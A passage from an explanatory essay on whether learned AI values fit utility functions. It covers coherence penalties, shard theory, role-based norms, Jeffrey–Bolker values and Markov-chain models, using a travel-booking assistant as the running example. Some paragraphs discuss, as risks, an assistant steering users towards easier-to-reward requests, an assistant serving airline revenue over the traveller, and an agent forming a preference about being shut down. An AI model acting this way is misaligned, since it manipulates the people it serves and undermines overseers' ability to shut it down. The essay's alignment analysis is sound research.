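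Defenders also argued that an agent with context-dependent values could build a strongly coherent successor. The agent, or human engineers, could put an existing model in a loop that proposes plans, scores each by a fixed goal and carries out the best. This reply is the hardest to dismiss because it doesn't depend on gradient descent selecting for coherence. But the utility function would belong to the deployed system, and the network inside it might remain as inconsistent as before.

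### Training directly for coherence

Andrews proposes adding the missing pressure to training. Representation theorems show that an agent's choices satisfy certain conditions if and only if they can be described as maximizing some objective. He therefore turns violations of these conditions into penalties, which trainers could calculate from a model's own answers without human labels. He uses three theorems that apply to a finite set of answers.

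| Theorem | What the model provides | What a zero penalty establishes |
|---|---|---|
| De Finetti | probabilities for related events | one probability distribution fits them all |
| Afriat | purchases at various prices and budgets | one utility function fits them all |
| Echenique and Saito | money divided between possible states at various prices | one set of beliefs and one utility function fit them all |

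The penalty for incoherent probabilities is the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee for each dollar staked. In the example with two forecasts of 0.6, the bettor stakes 50 cents against each event. The bettor loses 0.5 × 0.4 = $0.20 on the event that happens and earns 0.5 × 0.6 = $0.30 on the one that doesn't, so the penalty is 0.10.

Afriat's theorem concerns purchases. Suppose an assistant has $1,000 a month for seat upgrades and hotel nights. In May, an upgrade costs $200 and a night $100, and the assistant buys four upgrades and two nights. In June, the prices are reversed, and it buys two upgrades and four nights. In each month, it could have bought the other month's bundle for $800. No utility function on which more is always better fits both choices, since each bundle would have to be better than the other. The penalty, here 0.2, is the smallest proportion by which the budgets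 used to compare the bundles must shrink to remove the contradiction.

For the joint test, the same numbers can describe money that the assistant sets aside for two states, one in which the connection holds and one in which it fails. In May it buys $400 for the first state and $200 for the second, and in June it does the opposite. Each time, it buys more for the state whose payout has become relatively expensive, which a risk-averse expected-utility maximizer with fixed beliefs would not do. Andrews measures the violation by discounting the larger payouts until they no longer exceed the smaller ones. Here that means cutting $400 to $200, so the penalty is 0.5.

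A zero penalty means that the model's answers contain no violation of that kind of rationality, though new questions could still expose one. Simple questions make a zero penalty easier to achieve. Andrews notes that GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 out of 1 on average in a test based on Afriat's theorem, but the test used only two goods and a limited number of budgets. He knows of no tests of language models based on the joint theorem, and he doesn't train a model with any of the penalties. He also recommends keeping the model in one role during each test, since there is no reason to expect a forecaster and a shopper to share beliefs and tastes. Training with the penalties would therefore make each persona coherent, but it wouldn't necessarily make the weights coherent.

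Coherence training might also remove incomplete preferences that serve a purpose. Thornley, for example, wants to train agents that lack a preference about when people shut them down. He acknowledges two theorems showing that, under seemingly innocuous conditions, agents will rarely lack such a preference. Penalizing inconsistent choices about shutdown could make the problem worse by teaching the agent to form such a preference.

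Most importantly, as Andrews emphasizes, coherence does not restrict which objective fits the choices. An assistant that always serves the traveller and one that always maximizes the airline's revenue can both have a penalty of zero. Coherence training could give the utility-match definition a U to compare with the user's W, although many utility functions may still fit a finite set of answers. But the training would not push U towards W.

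Making a partly misaligned assistant more coherent could even make it worse. In the original Oslo example, booking the direct flight lowers the user's expected utility by 0.15. Suppose the assistant books that flight in 60 per cent of requests, depending on their wording, so its average regret is 0.09. Training could remove the inconsistency by making the assistant always book the Frankfurt ticket, which would reduce the regret to zero. But always booking the direct flight would be just as coherent, and would raise the regret to 0.15.

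## Accounts of learned values that do without a utility function

The aim of coherence training would be to give a network the utility function it lacks. Some researchers think it is a mistake to look for a utility function U in a network at all, and that U is hard to find because learned values have a different structure. They disagree about what should replace it, and some also object to describing people by utility functions.

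### Influences that depend on context

Alex Turner, who argued that reward is not what trained agents pursue, developed shard theory with Quintin Pope in 2022. They wanted to explain how human values form, and they expect values to form in much the same way in neural networks. In their account, a value is a "shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of a person whose brain's reward centre responds when she sees a friend smile. Learning then strengthens the thoughts that led to that moment, such as deciding to meet the friend or to tell a joke. This creates an influence towards friendship that is active only in some situations.

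A context can include what the person is thinking about. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2023), Pope discusses people who hide biscuits from themselves. An agent with a fixed utility for biscuits and another for fitness would weigh them the same way whether or not the packet was in view, so it would gain nothing by hiding the packet. Hiding makes sense if seeing a biscuit activates an influence that is inactive when the person thinks about her health in the abstract.

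Suppose the travel assistant has two such influences, one towards low prices and one towards punctuality. Its score for flight f in context c is

score(f, c) = Σ a_i(c) × v_i(f), summed over the influences i,

where v_i(f) is how strongly influence i favours the flight and a_i(c) is how active that influence is. The price influence gives the Frankfurt ticket 2 and the direct flight 0, and the punctuality influence gives them 0 and 3.

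| The request stresses | Activity of price | Activity of punctuality | Frankfurt | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the budget | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| the meeting | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The assistant books the Frankfurt option in the first case and the direct flight in the second. A utility function that took the request as an input would produce the same bookings, since the score is such a function. Shard theory and a context-dependent utility function can therefore predict exactly the same choices within a context.

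They differ when the assistant can affect which context comes next. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) consider a system that adds up a context-dependent reward R(s, c) over time. It has an incentive to enter contexts that yield more reward, for instance by persuading users to make easier requests. Here the best available score is 2 when the request stresses the budget and 3 when it stresses the meeting, so the assistant would steer the conversation towards the meeting. We can't infer this incentive from its bookings, because adding 5 to both scores in budget requests would reverse the incentive but leave every booking unchanged.

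If the price influence is active, an assistant made of shards might instead leave the user's calendar closed because it foresees that seeing a meeting would activate the punctuality influence, much as a person might hide biscuits to avoid eating them. An assistant that only reacts to the present context would not try to control which influences become active later. An evaluator could test an assistant by starting it from both kinds of request and letting it decide whether to open the calendar. If it preferred the same context whichever request it started from, that would suggest a single utility function over contexts, whereas a preference that changed with the request would suggest shards.

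The utility-match definition compares a single U with the user's. Describing the second pattern as a series of agents, one for each context and each with its own U, would keep utility functions but leave no single U to compare.

### Whether the influences settle into a compromise

Two influences that take turns can produce the wasteful everyday trade-offs described in the previous section. Suppose that in a budget request the assistant refuses to pay $50 to arrive three hours earlier, but in a meeting request it pays $300 to arrive 20 minutes earlier. If the two influences made every trade that avoided such waste, the assistant would choose as an expected-utility maximizer does.

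Pope used to think that shards would make all the trades of this kind that benefited them, but he now thinks doing so would take far too much computation. The system would have to predict which contexts it will meet and how active each influence will be in them. In the example, paying $50 extra now saves money on average only if the $300 choice has more than a one-in-six chance of coming up. Because there are many influences and a vast number of possible contexts, he suspects that the computation required grows exponentially. The trade would also be hard to enforce, because the price influence will be weak in exactly the requests where the assistant is supposed to save the $300.

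The argument that a compromise between values takes too much effort applies to a network that works out its own compromise in advance. It applies less well to training, which can push a network towards consistent trade-offs between values without predicting the contexts it will face. A rough compromise might also capture most of the benefit with little effort.

*What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* includes the criticism that a more agentic shard, one that plans ahead, would eventually dominate the others. According to the same discussion, some summaries of shard theory already assume this. If one shard does come to dominate, shard theory describes how a network's values begin, and a utility function could still describe the values it ends up with.

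Pope predicts that machine learning systems that optimize for roughly the same thing in every context will be of little use. His example is a language model that researchers had trained too hard to write positive text. It turned every conversation towards a wedding party, and when it could not, it ended the document and began a new one about a wedding. But this example shows only that a system with a crude, narrow aim is useless. An assistant with the single aim of carrying out its user's requests would behave differently from one context to the next and might be very useful. To test the prediction, researchers would have to say in advance which aims count as the same thing. Pope acknowledges that most of shard theory's successes so far are explanations of things people already knew.

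### Reasons, hard choices and roles

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to using a utility function to represent either the system's values or the user's. A preference ranking shows which option someone prefers, but not why. Two travellers might both prefer a direct flight to a connecting one, one because it is faster and the other because it burns less fuel. They could rank every flight the same way, but if a slow train became available, only the second might want it. An assistant that had learned only their ranking of flights would have no basis for predicting this.

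They propose modelling a human decision in three stages. The person first evaluates the options by separate standards, such as comfort or honesty. She then weighs these standards against one another as far as she can in that context, and finally chooses. The second stage may leave some options unranked. Suppose someone lives in a democracy where she risks severe poverty, and could move to a secure country without political freedom. She may think neither option is better, but also not think they are equally good. In that case the user has no utility function W for the assistant's utility function U to match.

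They also deny that rationality requires people or machines to fill in such gaps. They rely partly on the reply to money pumps described in the previous section, and partly on a result by Modibo Camara that, for a large class of utility functions, no computationally tractable procedure makes choices that satisfy the axioms. An agent with limited time may do better by its own standards by making approximate choices that are sometimes inconsistent.

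Their alternative is to align each system with standards suited to its social role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. For a general-purpose assistant, they suggest that the standard is the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant

- does not presume to be certain of what the user wants, or that her preferences in one context carry over to another
- leaves hard choices to her and helps her make them well informed
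- lets her values develop without manipulating them
- respects other people, and may refuse to help her harm them.

The third item addresses changes in a user's preferences, which the utility-match definition handles badly. An assistant that optimizes for the user's current preferences might shift them in ways she would not want, and it isn't clear how to weigh what she wants today against what she will want in ten years.

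The proposal is close to current practice. Companies that collect human feedback typically ask raters how well a reply follows instructions or whether it is harmful, not which reply they would like for themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that training on this feedback already aligns models with standards for a role, although developers describe it as learning preferences.

They allow for reward functions in narrow tasks, where people can usually say how they would trade one consideration against another. Travel planning is one of their examples. A reward function based on price and arrival time may therefore be adequate for the travel assistant as long as it only books trips, but the objection applies once the assistant also advises the user on whether to emigrate.

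One could reply that a standard is easy to turn into a utility function, with 1 for conduct that meets it and 0 for conduct that doesn't. A system that maximized this function over a long period would have a reason to seek out situations where the standard was easy to meet, so the incentive to manipulate contexts would return. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would prevent this with preferential gaps, so that the system ranked two futures only if they contained the same contexts in the same order. It would then have no reliable tendency to bring about one kind of request over another. They adapt this idea from Thornley's proposal for shutdown and admit that nobody yet knows how to build such a system at scale.

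The role-based account is harder to apply when standards conflict, as when an honest answer will upset the user. The ideal of a good assistant doesn't specify how much distress is acceptable for the sake of honesty. A utility function would, although perhaps only by using an arbitrary number that nobody had agreed on.

### Expected values without complete worlds

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) argues for keeping expected utility but rejects a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, a rational agent's utility function assigns a number to each complete physical description of the universe, and some program could compute that number.

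His replacement comes from Jeffrey and Bolker's decision theory, in which both probabilities and values attach to events, such as "the user arrives on time". For two events A and B that can't both happen,

V(A or B) = [P(A) × V(A) + P(B) × V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Suppose the assistant, considering the Frankfurt ticket, assigns a probability of 0.6 and a value of 1.1 to the user arriving on time and rested, and a probability of 0.3 and a value of 0.8 to her arriving on time but tired. The value of arriving on time is then (0.66 + 0.24)/0.9 = 1. If missing the meeting has the remaining probability of 0.1 and a value of 0, the value of buying the ticket is 0.9, as in the original example.

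In Demski's version, the agent assigns values directly to the events it can think about, whereas the reductive view would derive them all from the utilities of complete worlds. The formula requires only that these values be consistent with one another. The agent can always split an event into more detailed ones, and it never needs a complete description. This suits an agent without a full model of the world. The travel assistant has no description of the universe in terms of particles, but it could have expectations about meetings and missed connections. Demski finds it hard to believe that people have utility functions even approximately, and much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

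He also argues that the reductive view excludes reasonable preferences. Suppose an agent gets 10 for pressing a button on any day and −10 if it never presses it. A program that computed the utility of a complete history would have to search for a press, and would search forever if there was none. An agent that values events needs only the probability that it ever presses the button. Suppose it initially assigns a 10 per cent chance to never pressing, 45 per cent to pressing on the first day, 22.5 per cent to the second and so on, halving each time. The value is then 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. After three days without a press, the chance of never pressing has risen to 47 per cent and the value has fallen to about 0.6.

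A critical review of the post calls this case weak. It accepts that agents need a way to value things like human welfare without first translating them into physics, but argues that the Jeffrey–Bolker framework only hints at how. It also mentions another theory that addresses the problem while keeping a utility function. It points out that the button example depends on a convenient choice of probabilities. If a randomly chosen computer program pressed the button when it halted, no algorithm could compute the chance that the button is ever pressed. Demski replied that computability was only one of the separate points he had combined to sharpen the contrast. The objection does not refute his point about events.

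Under his account, an evaluator would no longer need the assistant's utility for complete outcomes. But the values still have to be consistent, so an assistant whose choices form a cycle fits this account no better than the old one. The framework also doesn't distinguish utility from expected utility. The value of 0.9 for the Frankfurt ticket already includes the assistant's opinion of the connection, and it isn't calculated from separate utilities that leave such opinions out. The difficulty of separating beliefs from goals is therefore built into the definition.

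### Choice without values

Economists can describe nearly any consistent chooser with a utility function, and many neuroscientists have gone further and looked for such a function in the brain. In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) argue that brains may not, by default, compute values, meaning numbers on a common scale that allow any two goods to be compared. They propose that people and animals instead often learn directly which action to take. This is only an analogy for neural networks, but it is a close one because the learning algorithms they have in mind belong to the same family as those that train language models.

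In an actor-critic algorithm, for example, the actor that makes the choices learns only tendencies to act. Suppose four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor may end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It behaves optimally, but its weights don't encode that the second action is better than the first or that the fourth is as good as the third.

An experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues shows the kind of behavior that could reveal such an agent. Participants learned which of two options won rewards more often and, separately, which of two others led to punishment less often. They then chose between the option that won rewards less often and the one that led to punishment less often. They tended to pick the punishing option, which they had learned to choose in its original pair.

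Researchers could run a similar test on the travel assistant. In training, some requests might offer two good airlines, with average rewards of 0.8 and 0.6, and others two poor ones, with 0.4 and 0.2. If the assistant starts by choosing evenly, the average reward is 0.7 in the first pair and 0.3 in the second. Training then makes it less likely to choose the 0.6 airline, which is below its pair's average, and more likely to choose the 0.4 airline, which is above. Offered those two together for the first time, an agent that had learned values would choose the 0.6 airline, while one that had learned only tendencies might choose the 0.4 airline. Choosing the 0.4 airline would not prove that the agent lacked values, since an agent that valued each airline relative to the one it was usually paired with would do the same.

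Hayden and Niv also question the evidence from brain recordings. In an early study, neurons responded strongly to an option when the alternative was worse and weakly when the alternative was better. This pattern looks more like a result of comparing the options than an input to the comparison. They propose a stricter test. If neurons represent value on a common scale, two offers of 0.05 ml of juice should together produce a response similar to one offer of 0.10 ml. They knew of no one who had tried it. The same test would suit the utility probes that researchers have trained on language models, with the response to two $50 vouchers compared to the response to one $100 voucher.

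### States and transitions

Nottingham spent a year trying to extract utility functions from language models before writing *Model AI decision-making through Markov chains, not utility functions*. A Markov chain is a set of states with a fixed probability of moving from each state to each of the others. For a language model, the state is the text so far, and the transition probabilities are the model's probabilities for the next token. Nottingham borrows Daniel Paleka's distinction between strong preferences, which persist when the wording or framing changes, and weak ones, which appear only as averages over many trials and can flip under different conditions. If most of a model's preferences are weak, a utility function mainly reflects the conditions of measurement.

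A reader of the post objected that neither random sampling nor the number of states rules out a utility function. The reader instead blamed the training data, which consists of miscellaneous text and fragments of people's behaviour rather than complete sequences of actions by a rational agent. The reader's first point seems right, since a policy can be random and still optimal for a training objective, as the KL penalty showed.

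Taken literally, the Markov description is also too easy to satisfy, because every language model fits it, much as every policy maximizes some utility function. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 texts of just ten tokens, so nobody could list the transitions.

Pope's version is more useful because it has fewer states. He suggests thinking of people and models as moving between goals depending on what they encounter. Suppose the travel assistant is in either a price state or a punctuality state. After each booking in a conversation, it switches with probability 0.1 if it is in the price state and 0.3 if it is in the punctuality state. In the long run it spends 0.3/(0.1 + 0.3) = 75 per cent of its time in the price state. A mixture of two orderings, with one drawn afresh for each booking, could give the same overall share. But under the chain, a price-driven booking is followed by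 another 90 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent under the mixture. Asking for several choices in one conversation, as suggested earlier, could distinguish the two models.

### Utility as an idealization

A defender of utility functions can accept much of this and reply that U only has to predict choices and was never meant to describe a mechanism. Hayden and Niv recall Milton Friedman's comparison with an expert billiards player, who makes shots as if he had mastered geometry, whether or not he has. The forced-choice experiments show that a utility function can predict choices.

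Accurate prediction alone does not make an idealization useful, though. Pope points out that researchers can sometimes replace a neural network with a procedure that minimizes an explicit "energy function" and produces identical outputs. Reading that procedure reveals no more about the network's preferences than reading the weights does. A useful idealization has to be much simpler than the network and still predict behaviour in settings that were not used to fit it. The earlier experiments on prizes and leisure activities show a mixed record by that standard.

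Each rival account suggests a definition of alignment as exact as the decision-theoretic one, though with limits of its own. This answers the defender's other reply, that the rivals lack such a definition.

| Account | What alignment could mean | What it could not express |
|---|---|---|
| Shards | in every context that can arise, the active influences lead to acceptable actions | how good the system is overall, since contexts share no scale |
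| Role-based norms | the system's conduct meets the agreed standards for its role | which action is best when standards conflict |
| Values of events | the system values events as the user would if she had its information | whether a disagreement is about facts or goals |
| Learned policies | the system makes good choices, including between options it has not seen together | how much better it considers one option than another |
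| Markov chains | on the inputs it will receive, the system is very unlikely to reach a forbidden state | why it would reach one, or what it would do in a state nobody has examined |

The last definition resembles one that Nottingham takes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith calls a system practically aligned if it does not misbehave on any input it will actually receive, and fully aligned if it would not misbehave on any physically possible input. Nottingham suggests starting with a tightly restricted range of inputs and widening it gradually. Even very low error rates matter when a system acts many times. If an assistant has a one in 1,000 chance of making a forbidden booking each time, it has a 63 per cent chance of making at least one over the course of 1,000 bookings.

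Most of these definitions are vaguer than the utility-match definition, because someone still has to say what counts as acceptable or forbidden. But a definition can be exact even if the system has no utility function. The regret definition uses only the system's policy and the user's W, so it applies equally well to a collection of shards or a table of habits. Only the objection from incommensurable values applies to it, because if that objection is correct, W does not exist.

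Even then an exact definition is possible. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention representing incomplete preferences by several numbers instead of one. Suppose two utility functions are both consistent with everything the user prefers:

| | Direct | Thursday | Frankfurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| First utility function | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Second utility function | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

One could count a booking as aligned unless another flight beats it by more than ε on both functions. With ε = 0.05, the direct and Thursday flights pass, and the Frankfurt flight fails because the direct flight beats it by 0.3 on the first function and 0.1 on the second. The assistant may book either of the flights the user cannot rank, or ask her to choose. The definition does not require the assistant to have a utility function of its own.
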